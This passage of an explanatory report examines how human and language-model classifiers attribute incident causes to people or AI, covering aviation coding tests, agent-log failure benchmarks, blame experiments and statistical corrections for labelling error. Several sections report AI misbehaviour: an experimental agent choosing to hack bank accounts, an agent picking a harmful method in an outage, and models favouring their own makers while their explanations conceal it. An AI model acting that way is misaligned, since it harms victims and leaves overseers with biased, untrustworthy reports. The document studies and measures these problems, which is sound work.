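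Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, reused that team's data but retrained the model instead of relying on the prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct codes and sound reasoning and penalised codes that don't exist in HFACS. On 100 accident descriptions, exact matches rose from 4% to 18%, and the share with at least one correct code rose from 74% to 88%. Two larger models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, had exact matches on 12% and 7%. With only 100 cases, the retrained model's lead over Gemini could be due to chance.

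GPT-5-mini also got at least one code right in 88% of cases, although nearly two thirds of the codes it gave were wrong. A model that listed every code would score 100% on this partial-match metric. Partial match is especially unsuitable for joint failures, because a model that named the pilot and missed the faulty equipment would get full credit. Exact match is too strict, because it scores an answer that misses one minor code the same as one that is entirely wrong. Precision and recall for each category would be more informative than either metric.

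Ahmadi and colleagues gave their test to no humans, although they suggest that HFACS coding is "manageable for human experts but difficult for current AI systems". In Ergai's study, trained coders agreed on the category of a single ready-made statement only 69% of the time. At that rate, two people would match on all three codes of a three-code accident about a third of the time. Ahmadi's test covered only the two lower levels of HFACS, so it doesn't show whether a model can identify failures by supervisors or companies.

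In a larger comparison, seven models from 2024 and 2025 coded 200 drone reports from a voluntary NASA reporting system, using all four levels of HFACS. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.58 for the weakest model to 0.76 for GPT-4o mini. On ten lower-level categories, human experts averaged an F1 of 0.73 and the best model, GPT-5-mini, averaged 0.67. Models scored higher than the experts in four of the ten categories.

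Two of those four wins are much less impressive because a program that always answered "yes" would also have beaten the experts. The reference labels included a decision error in 155 of the 200 reports, so this program would have an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.86 for the experts and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini. The labels included problems with mental awareness in 125 reports, so the program would score 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the experts and 0.79 for GPT-5-mini.

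The technology category matters most for joint failures, and its results depended heavily on the choice of model. The reference labels included a technology factor in 38% of reports. GPT-4o assigned one to 37% of reports, and GPT-5-mini to 69%. GPT-5-mini missed none of the technology factors in the reference labels, which might suit an investigator who plans to check every lead, but a count of its labels would suggest that technology played a part almost twice as often as the experts thought. More than a third of the factors GPT-4o missed were at the organisational level.

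The drone test may also overstate the models' performance because, by one description, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, drafted the reference labels and experts then checked them. People who start from a draft tend to leave doubtful entries unchanged, so coders should write their own answers before seeing any model's.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found a wider gap between people and a model. Their taxonomy for AI security incidents records details such as the attack, the system, its defences and the harm. Three of the researchers tagged five incidents and reached an average Jaccard index of 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only around 0.55, and the researchers concluded that language models should only support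 human coders. They don't report which version of ChatGPT they used or how many incidents it tagged. The Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement, so neither figure is comparable with a kappa.

### Agent logs with a planted error

All of these tests treat people's answers as correct. Research on AI agents can avoid relying on those answers, because an agent leaves a log of its steps and researchers can rerun the agent. When several agents fail at a shared task, a classifier reads the log and names the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the usual scores: the share of logs for which the classifier names the right agent, the share for which it names the right step, and sometimes the share for which it comes within a few steps of the right one.

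The Who&When benchmark started this line of work in 2025 with annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best methods first tested on it found the decisive step in only 25.5% of logs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. *AgenTracer* reported that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate, although a small specialised model did better.

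Researchers next planted the errors themselves. To build *Who&When Pro* (2026), they replayed a successful run exactly up to some point, inserted an error and let the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the runs that then failed. The planted error is therefore a but-for cause, unless the run would have failed by chance anyway. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. By October 2026, models did so well on single-agent runs that *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left them out as "nearly saturated" and tested only on 1,750 runs with several agents. The low scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what models can do now, at least when a failure has one planted cause.

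Real failures are messier, and a simple guess scores well on some benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In three of their sets of failures, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, and no model they tested did as well. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention such a failure is labeled at the step where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end.

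Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failures and found a step that made success impossible in only 11% of them. In the other 89%, the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped, so the "decisive step" depends on a stopping rule. When they gave Mistral-Small-24B the convention for what counts as decisive, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Much of its error had come from applying a different convention. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the content of the log.

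The same thing could easily happen with cause labels. If the reference coders always stop at the last human act, a classifier that always outputs "human" will score well, and one that traces causes further back will score badly, however careful its analysis. The prompt therefore needs the coders' written stopping rule. Even with that rule, it may be wrong to look for a single cause. In one collection that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% of 143 logs contained more than one annotated error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for reasonable disagreement among annotators about which steps caused a failure, and its benchmark keeps their different answers.

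The amount of evidence matters too. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that classifiers improved by up to 76.5% on the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* when they saw the full logs, including each agent's inputs, instead of only the agents' outputs. A news report usually contains far less than even a partial log, so high scores on agent logs don't carry over to incident databases.

These benchmarks also don't yet cover failures shared with a person, since they mostly test whether a classifier can identify which agent went wrong, and *CoEvo-RSI* kept only runs with a single error. But researchers could plant joint failures in the same way, by taking a successful run in which a simulated supervisor approves each risky action and inserting both a bad plan by the agent and a careless approval by the supervisor. If correcting either error alone makes the run succeed, both are but-for causes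 and "joint" is the right label. A writer could then turn each log into a short news story, with some stories quoting the company and others quoting the agent's critics, to test whether the classifier still finds both causes.

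## Checking whether a classifier favours the person or the machine

Two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes and still produce very different totals for people and AI systems. In this invented example, each labels 1,000 incidents, of which people caused 500 and AI systems caused 500.

| | Balanced mistakes | One-sided mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human incidents labelled "AI" | 50 | 100 |
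| AI incidents labelled "human" | 50 | 0 |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total labelled "AI" | 500 | 600 |

The first classifier's mistakes cancel out, so its totals are right even though a tenth of its labels are wrong. The second has an attribution bias, meaning it systematically names the machine (or the person) more often than the evidence supports. As with two human coders, neither agreement nor kappa shows whether the mistakes favour the person or the machine.

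Counting how often a classifier wrongly blames the person, and separately how often it wrongly blames the machine, would reveal a bias towards either one, unless the people who wrote the reference labels share that bias. People also write the news reports that a classifier reads, so human bias can enter through both the reports and the reference labels.

### How people judge a joint failure

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In the joint failures, the main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver didn't step in. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the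 death. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them.

When a person and a machine shared the car, the person's rating averaged 73 to 78 and the machine's 53 to 57. The machine's rating rose to about 68 when its partner was another machine, while the person's rating hardly depended on the partner. So participants seem to have excused the machine because a person was there, without adding much to the person's share. They didn't do this when only one driver erred. A secondary driver who wrongly swerved into a pedestrian was rated 87 if human and 84 if a machine. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so beliefs about competence don't explain why they excused the machine, and the researchers don't settle on a reason.

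*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people consider what a driver is able to do when assigning blame. The 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so. In different versions, the driver had been watching the road, looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

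Participants held the driver mainly responsible for the crash, rating the car and its manufacturer more than 50 points lower on a 100-point scale. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but did not assign that driver less responsibility. Whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream made no clear difference. One can defend this judgement of the news reader, who created the problem. The defence is weaker for the daydreamer, because it is hard to stay attentive while supervising a reliable machine. It does not apply to the driver who was watching the road, whom participants rated only about 10 points lower than the distracted drivers.

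Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they only partly controlled, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Unlike the car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and another reading misled them. News coverage drew on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the regulator, and concentrated on human error. One Associated Press story opened with the operators' mistakes and left the poor design of the control room to the end. A classifier that read only the top of that story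 would have had no machine to name as a cause. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She chose her cases to illustrate the concept, so they can't show how common it is.

Awad and colleagues describe something similar after the fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, when a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. No evidence supported it. Counts drawn from many news stories are harder to interpret. According to *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, distracted driving was a factor in 28.7% of reported crashes of partly automated cars and 9.8% of reported crashes of other vehicles. The difference could come from automation complacency, or from reporters looking for a distracted driver whenever a car was partly driving itself.

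### When people judge the machine more harshly

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave participants stories about crashes with a single driver, who was human for some participants and automated for others but made the same mistakes. Across two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed the automated driver more and rated it as more of a cause. They did so even in unfamiliar situations, where the researchers had expected them to make allowances for the machine. The gap was small, and in the second experiment the evidence for it was inconclusive in simple driving situations.

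Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied AI agents rather than cars. In their first experiment, a user told an AI system to make money, and the AI chose to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 80 as a cause of the losses and the user at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62.

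The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out. The table shows how strongly participants rated each party as a cause.

| Part played | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack accounts | 82 | 56 |
| Hacked accounts on the other's orders | 84 | 62 |
| Asked the other only to make money | 51 | 27 |
| Was asked to make money and chose to hack | 93 | 80 |

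The person scores higher than the AI in every row, by 13 to 26 points. In the first experiment, the AI scored higher because it had chosen the crime, and a person who made the same choice scored higher still. Someone who saw only that experiment would have wrongly concluded that people lean towards blaming the AI. The ratings in each row come from groups recruited for separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gaps are large and all in the same direction.

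### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Franklin and colleagues compared a lone machine with a lone human driver, while Awad and colleagues mainly compared two parties to the same crash. Someone can think worse of a lone machine than of a lone driver and still excuse the machine when a person was supposed to supervise it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Awad and colleagues also tested cars with only one driver, either a person or a machine. When that driver failed to avoid the pedestrian, both kinds scored about 76. Any extra blame for lone machines therefore seems to be weak or to depend on the story. The two-party comparison is the relevant one for a coder of joint failures.

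The wording of the question also matters. Carro and Lagnado found that when the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 20 points higher than the AI for cause and 39 points higher for blame. But when asked how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution, which is close to the but-for test, they rated the user and the AI about equally. That is encouraging for labelling rules built on the but-for test, since participants who blamed the two parties very differently still thought the harm depended on both. But when the AI chose the hacking itself, participants thought the losses less likely without the AI than without the user.

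Results also depend on who counts as "the machine". Awad and colleagues merged ratings of the car with ratings of its manufacturer in one experiment, whereas Beckers and colleagues kept them apart. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants rated the user as less of a cause but barely changed their rating of the AI. Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans had a similar effect. The user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing and participants rated each party on a separate scale. A news report that names more of a system's components could therefore make the user seem less of a cause.

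Removing a party also shifts blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. Each juror divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% of jurors assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

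If the company simply took over the AI's share of the blame, the user's and victim's shares would stay the same. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had faulted the AI, at least one of those shares rose. Expecting no change is a demanding standard, because a juror might just scale up everyone's share in proportion. Even allowing for this, the user's or victim's share rose more than proportionally in 26 of 95 verdicts. A taxonomy with no category for companies may similarly move blame from the company to the nearest person.

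So a tester shouldn't assume that people always blame the same side. The car experiments suggest that people will blame the driver more when the driver and the car both fail. But an AI agent that picks its own harmful method, as Kiro did in the Financial Times account of the Amazon outage, looks more like the case in which participants rated the AI as the main cause. None of these participants used written labelling rules, and trained coders may show less of either tendency.

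### What language models have shown so far

No published study appears to measure whether language models prefer human or AI causes when they label incident reports. The drone test described earlier comes close, since GPT-5-mini named technology factors far more often than they appeared in the reference labels. But the test didn't keep the story the same while changing who did what, so it can't show whether the model was reacting to the machine or to something else in the reports.

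*Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (2023) describes an early test that is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, name the human factors in incident reports. It matched safety analysts 61% of the time and was cautious about naming human factors. The test can't show whether the model was reluctant to blame people in particular or would have been just as cautious about equipment, because the researchers had selected only reports that analysts had already classified as mainly human-factors problems.

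Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, put 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame among people to 32 models. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two supposedly empty buildings to shell, and the platoon leader picks the one he knows has cleaners inside. The models' answers agreed only partly with those of two psychology experts, though larger models did better. The researchers kept only the questions on which both experts gave the same answer. This gives the benchmark clear answers but leaves out disputed cases, which most resemble joint failures.

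Models can also be more sensitive to wording than people are. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on stories about patients whose drinking, smoking or other habits may have made them ill. Asked whether the patients were responsible for those habits, models and people gave almost identical average answers, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But models were much less willing than people to say that a patient was "at fault" for missing out on a transplant. They also made a larger allowance for patients who hadn't known the risks. If the same pattern holds for incident reports, a prompt that asks who was "at fault" would produce fewer "human" labels than one that asks who was "responsible". A statement that a driver was never told of the car's limits might also sway a model more than a human coder.

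Asking a model to divide responsibility by percentage may not help much. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 shared credit and blame for decisions they made in pairs. They chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials and used a narrower range of answers than people did. A classifier that did the same would divide most joint failures evenly, so its totals would look balanced whatever the reports contained.

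### Models and their own makers

Researchers have better evidence that some models go easier on the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They scored how favourable each answer was, adjusting for how kind each model is in general and how bad each story is. On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 means a model is always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

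| Company | Partiality of its models |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | no clear evidence |

At each of the first four companies, the newest model was the least partial. The test included Claude Sonnet 4, which the MIT tracker has used as a classifier, and GPT-4o, which the OECD's monitor has used as one. The prompts asked for open discussion or advice rather than a label, so the scores don't directly show how often a model would mislabel a cause. Still, a model could easily play down its maker's part in an incident by labelling the cause "human".

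A model's explanation may not reveal its bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that were identical except for a company's name. In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so they warn against using the results to rank companies. The Claude models' responses often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely stated that it had affected the answer. The justifications that the MIT tracker stores with its labels therefore cannot replace a test for bias.

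Hiding the names of models from a judge can remove its bias towards some of them. Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of several answers. The answers all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. On a set of mathematical proofs, an agent running on Claude chose answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and answers labelled "GPT-4o" 26% of the time. An unbiased judge would have chosen each label 25% of the time. On a second set of questions, a general instruction to be fair removed the bias from the Claude agent but not from OpenAI's. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the names, removed it from both.

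### Five tests for attribution bias

Each test changes a detail that shouldn't affect an incident report's label, then compares the labels before and after the change. Lightly edited real reports are better than invented ones, because models sometimes treat an odd document as a likely test. The tester should run every version several times. The set also needs reports in which only one party failed, for comparison. Awad and colleagues found that people excused the machine only when both drivers had erred, so a test that used only reports of one party's failure could miss the bias.

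1. Swap the agents. Give the person's actions to the AI system and the system's actions to the person. This requires actions that either could perform, such as proposing a change or approving one. A daydreaming driver has no good equivalent in software.
2. Reverse the order of the parties, keeping every fact. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cites several studies in which models acting as judges favoured an answer because of its position or length.
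3. Remove the company's conclusion but keep its facts. For the Kiro outage, the words "user error" would go and the misconfigured access role would stay. The tester can then put an opposite conclusion in the mouth of a critic, to see whether the classifier follows whoever speaks.
4. Vary the amount of detail about each side, without adding evidence. The title of the driver's podcast or the version number of the software would do.
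5. Compare models from at least three developers on the same incidents, including some that involve each model's own maker. Then repeat the test with neutral names for the companies and products.

Versions of the prompt should not differ in what they imply about the model's identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling a model that it was a competitor's model reversed which company it favoured.

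### A worked swap test

In this invented test, 200 reports describe a change that wiped a database after one party proposed it and the other approved it without checking. In the original reports, an AI agent proposed the change and a person approved it. The swapped reports reverse the roles. The classifier has to answer "human" or "AI", because a forced choice shows which one it favours.

| What the classifier chose | Original label | Swapped label | Pairs |
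|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer both times | AI | Human | 96 |
| The approver both times | Human | AI | 44 |
| The person both times | Human | Human | 42 |
| The AI both times | AI | AI | 18 |

The classifier leans towards blaming the person. It labels 56% of all 400 reports "human", whereas a classifier unaffected by which party was the person would be at 50%, because the person and the AI each played both parts equally often. It chose "AI" for 114 of the 200 original reports (57%) and "human" for 138 of the 200 swapped reports. The original reports alone could suggest that it leans towards blaming AI, because the AI proposed the change in every one of them.

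The lean comes from the last two rows, where the label stayed the same although the parties had changed places:

lean = (H − A) / n = (42 − 18) / 200 = 12%

Here H is the number of pairs labelled "human" both times, A is the number labelled "AI" both times and n is the number of pairs. Random wavering would also put some pairs in these rows, but about equally many in each. A split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand. The approximate 95% interval is

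lean ± 1.96 × √(H + A − (H − A)²/n) / n

which gives 5% to 19%. The tester can be fairly sure that the lean exists but not of its size.

In the first two rows, the classifier chose the proposer more than twice as often as the approver. This might reflect how it assigns cause, or only that every report mentioned the proposer first. The tester can check by reversing the order of the parties. If the proposer's count then fell from 96 to 52 and the approver's rose from 44 to 88, the classifier would have chosen the first party mentioned 184 times out of 280 across both orders (66%), and the proposer only 148 times (53%). Most of its apparent preference for proposers would be an effect of word order. If the last two rows stayed at 42 and 18, word order would not explain the lean towards the person.

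A lean isn't always an error. If a company requires a person to make the final check, swapping the person and the AI changes who had that duty, so a label meant to express blame should perhaps change too. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that obeys an order as less free than a person who obeys the same order. That is a reasonable ground for blaming the AI less, but it doesn't affect whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The swap therefore shouldn't matter under rules that record but-for causes for people and machines alike. A classifier can also pass the swap test and still be wrong. For example, one that always named the proposer would have a lean of zero but would miss the approver's failure in every report.

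The fifth test needs a different comparison, because real incidents differ from one company to another. For example, a model made by company A might label 50% of A's incidents "AI" and 60% of company B's. The gap could exist because A's customers make more mistakes. If a third company's model labels 58% of A's incidents and 60% of B's "AI", a real difference between the incidents could account for about 2 points of the gap. The other 8 points suggest that A's model favours A. Company B's model would not suit this comparison, because it might favour B. The labels to recheck first are the MIT tracker's for incidents involving Claude, because it has used Anthropic's models, and the OECD monitor's for incidents involving ChatGPT, because it has used OpenAI's.

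## Turning cause labels into statistics

Even a classifier that leans towards neither side can produce a misleading total, because the total depends on what the rules do with joint failures. Suppose a machine alone caused 40% of the incidents in a database, a person alone caused 25%, and both contributed to the other 35%. If the taxonomy allows only one answer, coders have to file every joint failure under "human" or "AI":

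AI share = machine-only share + (joint share × fraction of joint failures labelled "AI")

Coders will report that AI caused 40% of incidents if they attribute every joint failure to the person, 75% if they attribute every joint failure to the machine, and 57.5% if they split the joint failures evenly.

The gap between the lowest and highest possible totals equals the joint share, so a reader who knows that share can work backwards from a published total. The MIT tracker labels about 71% of incidents "AI". If 10% of its incidents were joint failures and its labels were otherwise correct, machines alone would have caused between 61% and 71% of incidents, and would have had some part in between 71% and 81%. The tracker doesn't record joint failures, so readers can't calculate the actual ranges. Incidents with insufficient evidence also widen the range, since each might or might not belong in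 the total.

Publishing all three shares is simpler. A database can also report that machines contributed to 75% of incidents and people to 60%. Those figures add up to 135% because 35% of incidents are counted twice, but the total looks like a mistake to a reader who doesn't know that.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Once the rules for joint failures are settled, the classifier will still sometimes misapply them. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. It needs two numbers, which come from comparing the classifier with human coders. Sensitivity is the share of AI incidents (those the coders label "AI") that the classifier also labels "AI". Specificity is the share of all other incidents that it correctly labels as something else. The classifier's total mixes correct labels with false ones:

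observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here is the correction for an observed AI share of 70.7%, with two invented classifiers:

| | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents labelled "AI", per 100 incidents | 65 | 44 |
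| Other incidents labelled "AI", per 100 incidents | 6 | 27 |
| Corrected AI share | 72% | 46% |
| 95% interval | 64% to 80% | 32% to 60% |

The classifier with the higher sensitivity needs the bigger correction because it labels half of human-caused incidents "AI". It would look excellent in a test that checked only how well it recognised AI-caused incidents.

Neither 72% nor 46% estimates the tracker's real AI share. The MIT pilot pooled the cause label with two other fields, so it gives neither sensitivity nor specificity for "AI". Mylius reported an error rate in 2025, but for severity rather than cause. Spot-checks suggested that the severity rating was off by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

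The intervals assume that coders hand-labelled 100 AI incidents and 100 human ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction for language models that grade other models' answers. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/h + t² × s(1 − s)/a) / (s + c − 1)

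where p is the observed share among n incidents, t is the corrected share, s is sensitivity, c is specificity, and h and a are the numbers of hand-labelled human and AI incidents. Labelling thousands more incidents by machine shrinks only the term with n. For the classifier with a specificity of 0.50, most of the uncertainty comes from the term with h, so the coders should look for more human incidents.

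The divisor s + c − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with any corrected figure, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. The two classifiers in the table have J values of 0.70 and 0.45.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in use. A classifier judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its totals over 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, they drew 82 papers at random with replacement, varied the sensitivity and specificity within their own sampling error, applied the formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. Drawing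 whole papers accounts for the tendency of pairs from one paper to resemble each other. Someone counting AI incidents could likewise draw whole companies, since ten incidents at one carmaker are weaker evidence than ten at different carmakers.

### Adding the difference between people and the model

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Coders label a random sample by hand, and the analyst adds the average difference between their labels and the model's:

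corrected share = model's share + average (human label − model label)

An "AI" label counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose coders label a random sample of 200 of the tracker's 988 labelled incidents, and the model labels 557 of the other 788 as "AI", or 70.7%. In the sample, the model labels 30 incidents "AI" that the coders don't, and the coders label 10 "AI" that the model doesn't. The average difference between the coders' labels and the model's is (10 − 30)/200, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected share is 60.7%.

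The margin of error combines the uncertainty in the model's share with the uncertainty in the difference:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m)

Here p is the model's share among the n incidents without hand labels, d is the disagreement rate in the sample, b is the average difference, and m is the sample size. With p = 0.707, n = 788, d = 0.20, b = −0.10 and m = 200, the margin is 6.8 points, and the interval runs from 54% to 68%.

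That is no better than ignoring the model. The 200 hand labels alone would also have a margin of about 6.8 points. If the coders and the model had disagreed half as often, with 15 incidents one way and 5 the other, the margin would have been 5.4 points. Coders would need about 300 hand labels to match that without a model. So the classifier saves some work when it is good, but anyone who can afford a few hundred careful labels may not need its total at all. (The classifier still helps people to find particular incidents.)

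Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller error than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also recommended a version that gives the model's labels less weight when those labels are less informative.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the hand-labelled sample has a different mix of incidents from the database. If the hand-labelled set is half AI incidents and half human ones, the classifier with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 labels 55% of that set "AI", so the average difference is −5 points. Adding that to 70.7% gives 65.7%, but the right answer is 72%. Rogan–Gladen gets this right because it relies on the error rates for each kind of incident, which haven't changed.

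For a database, prediction-powered inference suits a fresh random sample, and Rogan–Gladen suits a sample that deliberately includes more of one cause. But if the coders add difficult joint failures, as a good test of the classifier requires, the classifier's error rates in the sample also change. Both methods then need weights that restore the database's mix of cases.

Both methods also move the total only towards what the coders would have said, so if the coders follow an arbitrary rule, the corrected total will be just as arbitrary. In the example with 35% joint failures, the corrected AI share would move to 40% if coders always named the person and to 75% if they always named the machine. With enough hand labels, each total could have a margin of error of 2 points, but the two intervals would still be far apart.

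### A corrected count of 6,639 incidents

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) tries a correction on real incident labels. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, ranks the main risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson help lead that ranking, which comes mostly from an expert vote, and they wanted to know whether incidents supported it. Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories or marked them as out of scope.

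The categories aren't causes, but the counting problem is the same. The researchers measured precision, the share of the incidents in a category that belong there. It ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search. In that last category, only about one in eight labels was right. They also estimated recall, which is another name for sensitivity. The basic correction for one category is

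corrected count = labelled count × precision / recall

For instance, a category with 100 labels, 13% precision and 50% recall has a corrected count of 26. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model that makes this kind of adjustment for every category and carries the uncertainty through to the ranking. (They write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. False labels by themselves call for a downward one, and only missed incidents push a count up.)

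Most of the corrected ranks were very uncertain, with intervals spanning ten or more of the 20 places. Prompt injection ranked first in the expert vote and twelfth by incidents, but the interval for its incident rank ran from fourth to eighteenth. The two rankings agreed weakly, with a weighted kappa of 0.20 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

The correction is weakest for the 342 incidents that came from AIAAIC and read like news stories, which makes them the closest to the AIID's records. All 323 separate precision checks were on technical security reports, so for the news-like incidents the researchers assumed that any precision from 0 to 100% was equally likely. In 16 of the 20 categories, they also had no direct measure of recall for these incidents and assumed it was around 1%. Correcting for a recall of 1% would multiply a count by 100, so this assumption can easily affect the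 result more than the data do.

One of the two researchers also decided the correct label for all 1,200 incidents in the reference set. He first labelled each incident without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, he overruled the consensus on 553 incidents (46%), so he seems to have changed his mind often. The votes may have helped him notice things he had missed, or he may have deferred to the models without good reason. A second reviewer could have helped to tell which.

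Such corrections can't fix some errors. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of the 20 categories, and human reviewers struggled to choose among them too. One version of the classifier never used "out of scope", although about 38% of the reference set belonged there. Correcting for missed cases can't restore a category the classifier never uses, because the correction multiplies a count of zero. The MIT taxonomy has no label for joint failures, so the same problem applies to them. A random hand-labelled sample could still estimate their share, but the classifier's labels would contribute nothing to the estimate.

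### The claim that drivers cause 94% of crashes

Road safety has a famous example of a one-answer field that became a fact about blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent investigators to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they recorded the movement beforehand, the event that made the crash imminent, the "critical reason" for that event, and other associated factors. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a summary by the statistician Santokh Singh, gives national estimates for the critical reason:

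| Critical reason assigned to | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Driver | 94% |
| Vehicle | 2% |
| Environment, such as a slick road | 2% |
| Unknown | 2% |

The critical reason is the immediate reason for the critical event, and often the last failure in the chain. Investigators normally assigned only one per crash, so they stopped tracing the causal chain very early. In the earlier stopped-truck example, an investigator would probably assign the critical reason to the inattentive driver and record any weakness in the car's monitoring as an associated factor, if at all.

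The summary warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault. It also explains that investigators inspected the vehicles mainly from the outside, so they could spot a bald tyre but had little chance of finding a fault inside the steering or the electronics. The 2% for vehicles therefore mainly reflects visible defects.

People dropped the warning anyway. In 2019 the Adirondack Daily Enterprise, a newspaper in New York State, ran the headline "Survey: Driver at fault in 94% of crashes" above an article that defined the critical reason correctly. A Maine resident told the state's legislature that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and that no data showed that vehicle inspections make roads safer. His testimony is in the legislature's files with a copy of NHTSA's summary attached, including the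 passage about the missing inspections. Without those inspections, the figure can't show that inspecting vehicles is pointless.

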